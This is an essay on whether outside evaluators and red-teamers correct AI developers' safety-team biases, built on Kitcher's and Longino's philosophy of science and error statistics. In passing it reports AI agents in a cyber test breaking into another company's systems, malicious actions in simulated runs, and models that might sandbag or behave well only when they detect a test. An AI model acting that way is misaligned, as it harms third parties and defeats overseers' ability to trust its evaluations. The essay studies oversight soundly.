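# Whether outside red-teaming and third-party evaluation correct the biases of AI developers' own safety teams

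## How developers and outsiders test AI models, and where bias can enter

Companies that build large AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test those models for danger before release. The employees who run the tests and advise on release are the developer-side safety team. A third-party evaluator is a person or body outside the company that tests its models or reviews its claims about their safety. Outsiders are meant to catch what the inside team missed or judged too leniently, because that team works for the firm that wants to sell the model and because people who work together tend to overlook the same things. Policy now relies on outside evaluation. NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that executives of six companies signed a White House document in 2026 pledging to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

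A safety evaluation is a structured test of what dangerous things a model can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can make it do. Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure ability, such as whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Others check for bad conduct, such as a model claiming to have finished work it never did. Red-teaming is an adversarial form of evaluation in which people or other models try to make the model fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses.

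Every such result depends on elicitation, the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability or worst behaviour. Too little effort can make a dangerous model look harmless. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the usual methods: rewording prompts, training the model further on the task, giving it software tools, and breaking its safeguards. The institute writes there that it has "a long way to go" before it could claim to come close to what a well-motivated attacker would get out of a model.

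Developers publish many of their test results and safety findings in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Some also write risk reports, in which they say how much danger they think their models pose and argue for that view.

### Who does the testing

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body of AI developers, describes the usual order of testing. Internal staff first check whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and, if it has, whether the safeguards bring the remaining risk low enough. Outsiders may then confirm the team's work, test the same claims by their own methods, or lend expertise and labour. These roles differ a lot in how much they could correct. An evaluator with her own method can expose a bad assumption, while one who lends labour carries out the developer's design and will probably reproduce its faults.

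Some outsiders are commercial contractors, such as Irregular, which tests models' skill at cyber-attacks, and Gray Swan, which builds automated red-teaming tools. The best-known evaluators are research organisations, most of them non-profits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how much models can do on their own, Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage, and SecureBio covers biology. Transluce is a research non-profit whose head of governance also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind AEF-1, a voluntary standard for such work. Developers take part in many of these tests but not all. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists its evaluations of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships, and its evaluation of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement.

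Governments also run testing institutes. The British one has been building its team since November 2023 and can use national-security information in its tests. Its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), started as the US AI Safety Institute in the Department of Commerce. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements in August 2024 to let the institute test new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Academics and bug-bounty hunters (people paid by a company for each flaw they report) mostly test publicly available systems. The whole field is small, and Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom gave NPR an estimate of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

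Buck, of the non-profit Redwood Research, separates generating facts from analysing evidence, though the same group can do both. METR and the UK institute generate facts when they run a dangerous-capability test. METR analyses evidence when it reads Anthropic's risk report and judges whether the argument holds. Buck suspects that developers will supply most of the relevant facts themselves in the period of greatest risk. If he is right, reviewers will mostly reason from material that the developer has selected.

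### One model from checkpoint to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, but began testing it well before then on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Earlier that summer, OpenAI agents running a cyber evaluation had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused some of its training, including Astra's, for two weeks and began requiring a set of alignment tests (tests of whether the model stays within its instructions and limits) before wider use by its own staff. Its team then tested Astra for skill in biology and cyber-attack, deception, and the ability to evade monitoring. On 1 September, the company announced that Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level at which its internal rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, requires stronger safeguards even during development.

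OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that the outsiders had less time. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version, and for two of them could read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. The UK institute tested alignment and monitoring but could not complete its monitoring tests on multi-step tasks, and it warned that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. SecureBio received pre-release checkpoints, including a "helpful-only" one, which answers requests that the public version would refuse. NPR found from SecureBio's disclosure that it had agreed with OpenAI on five business days but got four, and cut the scope of its work. The disclosure also notes that under AEF-1 an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

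On the UK institute's own scale, light, automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Tests with manual elicitation and some expert red-teaming take one to two weeks. Full red-teaming, and studies of how much a model helps human volunteers, can take several weeks. With four days, Astra's evaluators were working at the light end of that scale, on the most capable model OpenAI had broadly released. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes limited access, limited information and little time as common conditions for outside evaluators.

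Anthropic has started using another arrangement, embedded assessment, in which outsiders work inside the developer with access to its systems, staff and documents. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The terms of such deals, including who pays and who may cut passages from the report, greatly affect what they can achieve.

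### Bias and random error

Suppose a model's true success rate at some dangerous task is t, and each tester reports t + b + e. The term e is random error: it differs from tester to tester and averages out to zero. The term b is bias, an error in the same direction that all of them make. If n testers work independently and average their results, the expected squared error of the average is

b² + σ²/n

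where σ is the standard deviation of the random error. Say everyone underestimates by 10 percentage points and σ is also 10 points. A single tester will then typically be off by about 14 points, the average of ten testers by 10.5, and the average of a hundred by just over 10. Hiring more people of the same kind removes the noise and leaves the ten points untouched.

This is why correcting a shared bias takes a different kind of evaluator, not a larger safety team. The formula simplifies real cases, where evaluators' errors are often correlated, meaning that one evaluator's miss makes another's more likely. An outsider who trained in the same places as the developer's safety team and uses the same tests therefore adds less than a truly independent evaluator would.

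### Where a developer's bias can come from

Incentives are the obvious source of bias in developers' own testing. Staff at AI companies commonly hold shares, work to launch dates, and depend for promotion on people who want the launch to happen. Equity is the clearest case, and Anthropic states that outside evaluators "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating", a rule that would presumably disqualify much of its own safety team. Under these incentives, a tester who gets an ambiguous result days before a launch can decide in good faith that it needs no follow-up.

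Employees could still share assumptions that bias their tests even if they owned no company stock. OpenAI's biology testing rests on the hypothesis that hands-on laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon. Four tests check whether a model has reached the "High" level of danger in biology, and all four measure knowledge of that kind. If novices get stuck somewhere else, all four scores are misleading, and a fifth test based on the same hypothesis would not help. OpenAI supplements these tests with red-teaming, external testing and laboratory studies. But SecureBio, an outside group, supplied the questions for one of the four, so insiders and outsiders also share some of the test material.

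Bias can also enter when developers choose which tests to run and which results to report. On one set of laboratory questions, Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning line. Many of the answers marked wrong were refusals, and if refusals count as correct, the score rises to 90%. OpenAI reported both scores and used the higher one, which is the cautious choice, but a company could have reported only the lower score without stating anything false. For this reason, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies must test models both before and after adding safeguards, and report both results. Companies differ in what they report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found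 that each contained useful details the other two lacked.

### How good the evidence of bias is, and the case for insiders

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) lists protection against "blind spots" and "self-confirmation" among the company's reasons for inviting outside testers. It acknowledges the risk of bias but doesn't measure it.

Cases where a developer claimed more than its tests showed are better evidence. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the alignment section of the system card to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra had attacked none of the tempting but forbidden targets planted there. The UK institute, using a different simulated scenario, had recorded malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support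 their claims*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the same criticism of AI companies in general. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, reports that outsiders who repeat a developer's tests often find subtle but important problems, which can include coding errors and unrecognised biases in scoring.

So developers have sometimes erred in the direction one would expect from people who want to release a model, but this evidence does not establish how large the error is on average. The forum does not say which way the errors it has in mind tend to run, the UK institute was not repeating OpenAI's test, and the essay is one critic's reading. None of these sources has insiders and outsiders judge the same model on the same question, with the right answer known, which a clean measurement would require.

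There is also a serious case for trusting insiders, who know the system best and can run some tests that nobody else can. To learn how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become in the hands of malicious users, OpenAI retrained it for harmful uses, at a scale that few organisations outside the large developers could manage. OpenAI asked outsiders to review the method because they could not have repeated the work.

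Insiders may also care more about safety than anyone else, since many chose the job for that reason. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they believe nobody is watching, an admission that could hurt the company's image. OpenAI admits in the Astra card that if the model covertly tried to underperform on tests, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". OpenAI also rated Astra Critical in its own assessment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

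A further but weaker argument is that developers are harmed when their models fail. When OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment, the break-in happened at another company. A developer suffers only part of the harm from an accident but gets most of the benefit of moving fast, so it will tend to be less cautious than everyone else would want. The other two arguments stand, but they leave a trade-off, because the people with the most information and skill usually also have the greatest conflicts of interest. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, lists companies' conflicts of interest as a key challenge, alongside the information and skill the work demands.

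### What counts as a correction

It is easy to give outsiders too much credit, or too little, by running together three different results.

- A new finding: the outsider discovers something the developer's team had missed.
- A changed conclusion: the developer alters what it states about the model's risk. When METR (2026) reviewed one section of an Anthropic risk report, for example, it expected Anthropic to update the public text along the lines that METR's revised review had anticipated.
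- Changed conduct: the developer retrains the model, adds a safeguard, restricts access or delays the release.

An outside evaluator's finding may not lead to a fix. It may arrive days before a launch, when a fix would mean more training and another round of tests. The developer can also reply that the scenario was artificial, or that safeguards outside the model already cover the problem. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) followed up 179 outside findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding. Companies also fix problems without announcing it, so 86% is better read as an upper limit on inaction than as an estimate of it. When a company does this, the public can't tell whether it acted.

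A developer may change its conclusions without changing its conduct, since a company can reword its risk report and release the same model on the same day. Engineers also sometimes patch a flaw without anyone revising the report. Showing uptake, meaning a change in belief or conduct that the developer makes in response to criticism, therefore requires separate evidence for each kind of change.

An outside evaluator does not correct a safety team by reporting a finding the team already had. OpenAI measured Astra at 56% on SecureBio's virology questions, and SecureBio's own virology test gave 58%. The agreement is useful to readers who would not take OpenAI's word for it, and the outside test might have exposed a false claim, but the result did not change what OpenAI believed. Crediting an outsider with a correction requires knowing what the team knew before the outsider reported, and a system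 card that presents everyone's results together on launch day seldom shows the order in which they came in.

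## Kitcher's model of divided research effort

The division of cognitive labour is philosophers of science's term for how a community's researchers are spread over different methods or theories. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Philip Kitcher (1990) argued that a community can gain when some of its members work on an approach that everyone, those members included, considers inferior. By the same reasoning, an outside evaluator may be useful even if its methods are less effective than those of a developer's safety team. Kitcher also argued that ambitious, self-interested researchers may spread themselves out better than high-minded ones do.

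### From phlogiston to the molecule

Chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance they thought escaped from burning things. Almost every chemist in Europe accepted the theory in 1774, but it had been abandoned by 1804. Kitcher imagines that just before noon on 23 April 1787 the evidence favoured phlogiston over Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry by 0.51 to 0.49, and that an experiment of Lavoisier's at noon reversed the numbers. If every chemist follows the evidence, they all change sides when the news arrives. None of them has made a mistake, but a ruler who could assign chemists to theories would have kept some on each side, because such a small lead could easily reverse again.

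Kitcher thinks that real sciences have benefited from holdouts. Joseph Priestley probably defended phlogiston for longer than was reasonable, and Kitcher thinks this was no bad thing for chemistry. In the 1920s and 1930s geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents, yet Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists went on developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift.

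One reply is that a chemist can believe the better theory and work on the other one. Kitcher answers that someone who only wants true beliefs for herself has no reason to do this, since working on a theory that is probably false will probably lead her to more falsehoods. She has a reason only if she considers what her colleagues are doing and wants the whole community to reach the truth. *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”*, an online forum post, objects that truth-seekers facing odds of 51 to 49 would suspend judgement and explore both theories. This objection seems right about the phlogiston story, but it is weaker when one option is clearly better, as in Kitcher's main example.

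In the example, chemists want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs to rule out possible structures (method I) or guess and build toy models (method II). Everyone agrees that X-rays give a chemist the better chance, so every chemist uses them. Kitcher writes that the chemists "are still working on the problem," and he adds later that only method II could have solved it.

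### The best split

Suppose there are N researchers, of whom n use method I and the rest use method II. Kitcher writes p₁(n) for the chance that method I finds the structure with n people working on it, and calls this a return function. It starts at zero, rises with each added worker, and levels off at p₁, the method's chance of success with unlimited labour. He assumes that the two methods never both succeed and that any answer is "recognizably either correct or incorrect". The community's chance of success is then p₁(n) + p₂(N − n).

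The simpler of his two return functions is

p_i(n) = p_i(1 − e^(−kn))

where k measures how quickly a method responds to extra workers. The first few add the most and later ones add less and less. The community does best when one more worker would add the same amount to either method, because otherwise it could gain by moving somebody. Setting the two rates equal gives p₁ke^(−kn) = p₂ke^(−k(N−n)), and solving for n gives

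n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k

Suppose there are 20 researchers, with k = 0.5, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3. If all 20 use method I, they succeed with probability 0.60. The formula gives n = 10.7, and the nearest whole split, 11 and 9, succeeds with probability 0.894. Once 11 researchers are using method I, more would add little, so moving the other nine to method II lowers method I's chance of success by only about 0.002 and adds a chance of nearly 0.30 that method II succeeds.

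The model does not always favour diversity. Dividing the community helps only if ln p₁ − ln p₂ is less than kN, so everyone should stay on the better method when there are few workers, when each adds little, or when the second method is much worse. If k were 0.03 in the example, kN would be 0.6, just under the 0.69 difference between the logarithms, and all 20 workers should use X-rays.

### Why prize-seekers spread out

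Kitcher then supposes that the researchers care only about a prize for finding the structure. If a method succeeds, everyone using it is equally likely to win, so each person on method I has a chance of p₁(n)/n. This works like a lottery in which each ticket loses value as more people buy one. Somebody on method I will switch if

p₂(N − n + 1)/(N − n + 1) > p₁(n)/n

and the community settles where nobody gains by moving in either direction. When both methods are near their ceilings, that point lies close to n = p₁N/(p₁ + p₂), which is 13.3 in the example.

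In whole numbers, the stable split is 14 people on method I and 6 on method II. Each person on method I then has a chance of 0.0428, which would fall to 0.0416 if she became the seventh on method II. Each person on method II has a chance of 0.0475, which would fall to 0.0400 if she became the fifteenth on method I, so nobody gains by switching. A split of 13 and 7 is not stable, because someone on method II could raise her chance from 0.0416 to 0.0428 by switching. At 14 and 6 the community succeeds with probability 0.885, about one percentage point below the maximum.

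The prize-seekers can also reach this division from the worst starting point, with all 20 on method I. Each then has a 0.03 chance of winning the prize, and the first to leave raises hers to 0.118. A small loss remains because three too many people stay with the more promising method. They compare average shares, while the community's interest depends on what the next worker adds.

Vanity and greed can therefore help spread researchers across methods. The high-minded chemists all chose the same method because they judged the methods on their merits, while the prize-seekers also considered how crowded each method was, so some of them chose the neglected one. Kitcher mentions stubbornness, personal and national loyalty and political commitment as other motives that might have a similar effect.

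### When self-interest fails

The mechanism can break down if a method needs a critical mass of people before it gets anywhere. For such cases Kitcher uses an S-shaped return function:

p_i(n) = p_i(3n² − 2n³/kN)/k²N² for n below kN, and p_i from there on.

Here k is the fraction of the community that a method needs to reach its ceiling. If the ceilings stay at 0.6 and 0.3, k is 0.3, and everyone starts on method I, the outcome depends on the community's size. In a community of 10, a researcher who switches to method II alone raises her chance of the prize from 0.060 to 0.078, so she switches. In a community of 20, each method needs six people instead of three to reach its ceiling, and switching alone would lower her chance from 0.030 to 0.022. Everyone therefore stays on method I, and the community's chance of success remains 0.60, although any split with at least six people on each method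 would raise it to 0.90.

Kitcher's remedy is for several people to move together, for instance because a laboratory director takes her graduate students with her. Two are enough in this example. Each would have a chance of 0.039, and others would then gain by following one at a time. Kitcher concludes, slightly mischievously, that some local autocracy makes a scientific community more flexible.

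His return to the phlogiston problem at the end of the paper depends on another strong assumption. Call the chances that the two theories are true q₁ and q₂. If everyone works on the true theory the community gains u₁, and if everyone works on the false one it loses u₁. If it divides and the dispute is settled, it gains a smaller amount, u₂. Let p be the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems when enough people work on it. Dividing is then better whenever

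p·u₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁

The right-hand side is only 0.02u₁ at 0.51 to 0.49, so the community should nearly always divide its effort. This result requires that a false theory never overcomes all its problems, an assumption Kitcher calls "very optimistic". He says more realistic versions get complicated.

### Rewards, institutions and different standards

Scientists compete for a real reward that resembles Kitcher's prize. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets all the credit, however close others came. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens explained the rule as a way to divide effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. It works best where a second success adds little to the first, as with finding the structure of a molecule.

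Strevens later qualified this picture. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, recounts his explanation of why real scientists crowd into mainstream projects more than they should. Often nobody can measure a project's success for years, so other scientists judge it in the meantime. A researcher who picks an unpopular project risks having her peers underrate it and cut off its funding before it can produce results.

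Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg criticized models like Kitcher's more broadly for assuming that researchers respond rationally to incentives, choose from a fixed list of projects, know what everyone else is working on, and know each project's chance of success. Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, describes an alternative in which approaches are points on a landscape. Each point has a payoff, and researchers discover the shape of the landscape only by exploring it. This is probably closer to the situation of someone testing a new AI model, who has no list of the ways it might fail.

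Kitcher's model also treats all researchers as alike, so it leaves out much of what makes a mixed community useful. In his review of these models, *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor* (2013), Muldoon concludes that many of the benefits of dividing the work come from differences among the people doing it. He also finds burdens, particularly where researchers judge results by different standards. The simulations in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?* suggest that sharing work can reduce these burdens. Communities with diverse standards gained greatly when scientists shared every approach they had explored, including those they thought worthless.

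Viola objects that Kitcher considers an imaginary ruler and individual choice but overlooks the institutions in between. Funding bodies cannot order a scientist to use a method, but they can make it much more attractive. His example is the Human Brain Project, a European Commission flagship project that set out to simulate a brain on computers from single neurons upwards. In July 2014, almost 800 scientists signed an open letter asking the Commission to reconsider how it allocated the money, so that research starting from the brain's higher functions would not be squeezed out. The Commission's choice probably affected the balance between the two approaches more than any neuroscientist's calculation about credit.

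He adds that switching methods takes time. A crystallographer needs at least a few weeks to set up for model-building, and other changes take months of training. Communities therefore get diversity more easily by training and hiring different people than by persuading established ones to convert. But hiring can also entrench a method, since a professor committed to one approach is unlikely to appoint someone who uses a rival one. An evaluation organisation that recruits from developers' safety teams could have the same problem.

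### Criticism in Kitcher's later work

Kitcher's 1990 model does not include criticism between researchers. The chemists on method II help the community by pursuing a different method, and they never need to read a paper by the chemists on method I. This is a serious gap when the question is whether outsiders correct insiders.

Kitcher developed the model further in the eighth chapter of *The Advancement of Science* (1993), where he called researchers who seek only truth epistemically "pure" and those who also want credit "sullied". Rolin (2019), in *The Epistemic Significance of Diversity*, contrasts Kitcher's approach with Helen Longino's, which values diversity largely because it produces criticism. Longino objected that both kinds of researcher can rely on value-laden assumptions without noticing them, so sorting people by motive does not reveal the bias. Rolin also reports Manuela Fernández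 Pinto's objection that Kitcher's approach focuses on interests that help inquiry and overlooks those that harm it, for instance by introducing sexist or racist bias. Both objections apply to AI developers, whose testers can share assumptions as well as incentives.

Diverse standpoints have a larger part in Kitcher's 2011 book, *Science in a Democratic Society*. Brown explains in a review that, for Kitcher, a claim becomes public knowledge only if the relevant researchers judge it true enough and significant enough. How true is true enough depends partly on the harm a mistake would do. That is a value judgement, and Kitcher thinks nobody is an expert on those. He holds that such judgements should be ones that would be endorsed in an ideal conversation, in which all present and future people took part and engaged fully with one another. The public should also be able to understand the researchers'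 methods well enough to trust them. Richardson, in *Philip Kitcher, Science in a Democratic Society*, notes that Kitcher rejects both a science answerable only to its own standards and unconstrained majority rule by untutored citizens.

Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is a judgement of this kind. On Kitcher's account, a safety team's technical skill gives it authority over the test results but no special authority over how much risk other people should bear. But the ideal conversation can never take place, and Brown complains that Kitcher seems content to let an elite decide as long as it comes close to the right conclusions. A developer could claim that its release decision met that standard without consulting anyone outside the company, so the standard is weaker than a requirement for outside review.

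### How much carries over to safety evaluation

Kitcher's model gives a good reason to use outside testers even if they are no better than the developer's own team. Once the team has found most of what its own methods can find, a weaker tester with different methods may add more than another strong tester with the same ones. Outside testers don't need pure motives either, because someone who wants to make her name by breaking OpenAI's newest model has good reason to look where OpenAI did not.

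The size of the benefit depends heavily on the assumption that the two methods never both succeed. Kitcher adopted it to simplify the algebra and says he would reach similar conclusions without it. The general pattern does hold, but the numbers change a lot. Suppose the two methods are ways of looking for a dangerous flaw in an AI model, with the same return functions as before. If they succeed independently of each other, 11 and 9 is still the best split, but it finds the flaw with probability 0.72 instead of 0.89. If method II succeeds only when method I would have succeeded anyway, that split finds the flaw with probability slightly less than 0.60, and the nine people on method II are wasted. The benefit of adding an outsider therefore depends on whether they catch flaws that the insider's method misses.

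A bias shared by everyone causes more trouble. Kitcher's researchers have no bias, as distinguished earlier from random error, because they all know each method's true chance of success. Suppose instead that they all put the ceiling of method II at 0.05 when it is really 0.3. Under the first return function, the first person to leave method I would expect a chance of about 0.02 at the prize, compared with 0.03 if she stayed. Nobody leaves, and the community's chance of success stays at 0.60. Viola suggests that motives other than truth-seeking might help scientists who agree on a wrong estimate. Stubbornness or loyalty to a school might help, but ambition alone would not, because an ambitious researcher would calculate from the same wrong estimate. The model therefore shows how to divide effort when people roughly know what each method is worth, but it has no mechanism for correcting them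 when they are all wrong.

Kitcher's model also assumes that people recognise the right answer when somebody finds it. A working attack on an AI model comes fairly close to meeting this assumption, since another tester can run it and see the result. But people can dispute how much the attack matters. The developer has reason to play it down, and a tester who wants credit may exaggerate it.

Clean results are harder still to interpret, because a tester cannot directly show that a model has no dangerous flaw. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has such a flaw, and that testing would reveal an existing flaw with probability 0.60. After a clean test, the chance of a flaw is still 29%. It falls to 22% if the detection probability is 0.72, and to about 10% if it is 0.894. Dividing the work between methods thus makes a clean result more informative, which counts in favour of Kitcher's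 model. But the calculation requires the probability that the tests would have caught the flaw, which nobody can learn from a test that found nothing.

Kitcher's optimistic assumption about theories is less plausible for AI. He supposes that nature, though not forthcoming, is "also not hostile", so a theory that overcomes all its problems is true. For AI, the equivalent assumption is that a model that passes all its tests is safe. A model that behaved well only when it detected a test would violate this assumption, and OpenAI has conceded that it probably could not reliably catch one of its models covertly underperforming.

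The priority rule, which rewards only the first discovery, is also a poor fit for safety testing. While a second chemist who finds the same structure adds little, a second safety tester who finds a different flaw adds a great deal, because repairing the first flaw may leave the other open. A tester who confirms a clean result by an independent method also provides needed information. The priority rule would reward these testers too little. Secrecy further weakens the incentive to try different methods. Prize-seekers spread out because they can see which methods are crowded, but an evaluator who doesn't know what the developer has already tried cannot look for the gaps.

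The largest difference is who awards the prize. Kitcher's chemists compete for a prize offered by people who want the answer, whereas an outside evaluator may depend for fees, access and future contracts on a company that would prefer her to find nothing serious. Suppose finding a flaw is worth R to her in reputation and costs her L in lost business. If R is larger, she still has a selfish reason to choose neglected methods, much as Kitcher describes. If L is larger, she has a selfish reason to choose the method least likely to find anything, and her testing gets worse the more shrewdly she pursues her own interest.

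The developer and the public may also want different things from a test. Kitcher's general definition of a conflict between individual and community rationality allows researchers to have different goals, and it counts a conflict only where another distribution of effort would serve every one of those goals better. He then simplifies by giving everyone the same goal. Magnus (2007) traces the difficulties in Kitcher's accounts to the way they attribute a function to science. If a developer mainly wants to launch on time and the public mainly wants to learn about dangers, there may be no other way to divide the testing that serves both goals better.

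Bug bounties come closest to Kitcher's prize because they pay for flaws found, but the developer usually sets the terms and decides which findings qualify. If a government or foundation offered the prize instead, evaluators would not have to fear losing a client. The funder would have to decide which findings were real and how serious they were, a problem Kitcher's chemists did not face.

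## When criticism from outside can correct a shared bias

Kitcher's model of divided research effort gives a reason to try several methods. But the researchers in the model never criticise one another, so if they all underrate the same method, nothing corrects them. A second philosophical argument for diversity addresses this case. People who share an assumption seldom notice it, so it usually takes someone who doesn't share it to point it out.

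The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) traces the idea back to John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that human judgement is fallible and that people who consider a question from only one point of view end up with partial opinions. Open criticism helps them correct their mistaken beliefs and gives them better reasons for their correct ones. Karl Popper thought science advanced when scientists showed that one another's theories were false, so he valued criticism for eliminating bad theories, not for improving them. An outside tester offers Popper's kind of criticism when she breaks a safeguard that the developer believed was secure, and Mill's kind when she agrees that a model is safe enough to release but shows that the developer's argument for releasing it is poor.

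The philosopher Helen Longino gave the fullest account of why honesty and care may not be enough for an insider to do both jobs.

### Evidence and hidden assumptions

Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), starts from a gap between data and the claims scientists base on them. When scientists observe that two things occur together, they need background assumptions to treat the correlation as evidence that one causes the other. People with different assumptions can therefore reasonably take the same data as evidence for different hypotheses.

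Safety tests have this gap too. Astra attacked none of the forbidden targets in OpenAI's simulation, but that is evidence of good behaviour elsewhere only if we assume the model would act the same way in a different setting, or when it did not suspect a test. A team that took this for granted would find the result reassuring and have no reason to write the assumption down. Running the same test another thousand times would make the team more confident without checking the assumption.

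Longino thinks the remedy for shared bias is critics with other points of view. They cannot rid a science of all background assumptions, but they can prevent any set of assumptions from dominating merely because of its "commonality or invisibility".

### Longino's four conditions

Criticism can correct a shared bias only in a suitable community, and Longino sets four conditions for one. Rolin (2021) classes these conditions as norms for communities rather than for individual scientists. If that is right, a company and its evaluators must change how they organize their work to meet the conditions, because a safety researcher cannot meet them just by being more scrupulous.

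A community needs publicly recognised forums where people can criticise evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning. A developer would have to publish enough about its tests for outsiders to find fault with them, and evaluators would need somewhere to publish that the developer does not edit. A system card only partly qualifies, because the developer writes it. Some findings, such as a method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon, cannot be made fully public. For these, a closed forum of vetted critics could partly replace public criticism, though the public could not check the result.

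*Uptake* requires a community's beliefs to change over time in response to criticism, not just that the community tolerate dissent. A developer must either revise its claims in response to an objection or explain why the objection fails. Longino later added that critics must take account of the replies they receive, so an evaluator who repeats last year's complaint after the developer has answered it also violates the condition. One unanswered finding proves little about uptake, so judging a developer on this condition would require its record over several releases.

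*Shared public standards.* Critics need standards that the other side also accepts, such as a danger threshold that the developer wrote down before testing. Standards also limit the criticisms that a community must answer. In a safety review, for example, OpenAI need not answer complaints about its model's writing style. But Longino insists that people may criticise the standards themselves, which matters because developers write most of their own. An evaluator who may check only whether a model crossed the company's threshold cannot help if the threshold itself is wrong.

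Longino's condition of *tempered equality of intellectual authority* requires agreement to come from argument, without anyone using political or economic power to get it or excluding relevant perspectives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains "tempered" to mean that any perspective starts with some claim to a hearing but can lose its standing by failing to engage with criticism. Longino does not mean that everyone's opinion counts equally on every subject, whatever their training. This is probably the hardest condition for an AI developer to meet, because the developer owns the model, controls access to it and can end an argument by releasing it. At a minimum, evaluators would need enough evidence to press an objection, and the company would have to answer them with reasons.

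Research on cervical cancer shows what happens when the last condition fails. Harald zur Hausen's group found evidence that human papillomavirus causes the disease, at a time when most researchers thought infections had nothing to do with cancer. According to *Epistemic Inclusion as the Key to Benefiting from Cognitive Diversity in Science* (2023), other scientists dismissed the findings partly because the group spoke imperfect English. Zur Hausen had data and a venue, but his audience did not treat him as an equal, so they were slow to accept the work, for which he later won a Nobel Prize. The paper also distinguishes integration, in which newcomers adopt the majority's approach, from inclusion, in which both sides change theirs. An evaluator who only runs the developer's own tests is integrated in this sense, and her different viewpoint probably won't affect the result.

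Freedman, in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity* (2009), objects that Longino's account reduces objectivity to agreement about standards that depend on context. Freedman concludes that Longino has given a political reason for wanting diversity, although she meant to give one based on knowledge. If Freedman is right, a developer and its evaluators could satisfy all four of Longino's conditions and still agree on something false. The objection is weaker when a tester can demonstrate her claim, because whether an attack on a model works doesn't depend on what people have agreed. It is more serious for judgements about future harm, which nobody can check by running an attack.

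### What correlated errors cost

Statistics can show how much it matters that evaluators differ. Suppose m evaluators estimate how often a model succeeds at a dangerous task. Each makes an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. We can split each error into a part that all the evaluators have in common, with variance ρσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging the estimates divides the variance of the private part by m but leaves the common part alone, so the variance of the average is

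σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m]

With σ² = 1 and five evaluators, the variance is 0.68 if the correlation ρ is 0.6 and 0.28 if ρ is 0.1. It would be 0.20 if they were fully independent. The five are therefore equivalent to about one and a half independent evaluators when ρ is 0.6, and about three and a half when ρ is 0.1. Adding evaluators can't make up for a high correlation. When ρ is 0.6, the variance never falls below 0.6 however many there are, while two evaluators with ρ at 0.1 have a variance of 0.55.

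The part of the error that evaluators share can still vary from one model to the next. A set of test questions might happen to favor one model over another, so everyone who uses it overrates the first and underrates the second. A shared bias, however, goes in the same direction for every model, so averaging over models or evaluators does not reduce it.

Adding one unbiased person's estimate to an average reduces a shared bias only a little. If five insiders each underestimate a danger by 10 percentage points and an outsider has no bias, the average of the six estimates is still 8.3 points too low. If the outsider instead convinces the insiders that the assumption behind their estimates is wrong, the whole error can disappear. Criticism can therefore correct a shared bias more fully than averaging can, but only if the insiders accept it.

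Looking for flaws is different, because one success is enough. Let q be the chance that a team misses a particular flaw. If two teams are equally good and their misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss it is

q² + ρq(1 − q)

If a developer's team and an outside team each miss a flaw 30% of the time, both will miss it 9% of the time if their misses are independent, and 21.6% of the time if their misses correlate at 0.6. With that correlation, the outside team misses the flaw 72% of the time when the developer's team has missed it. An independent outsider with a 72% miss rate would be just as useful for catching what the developer's team misses, but a developer comparing track records would probably choose the correlated team.

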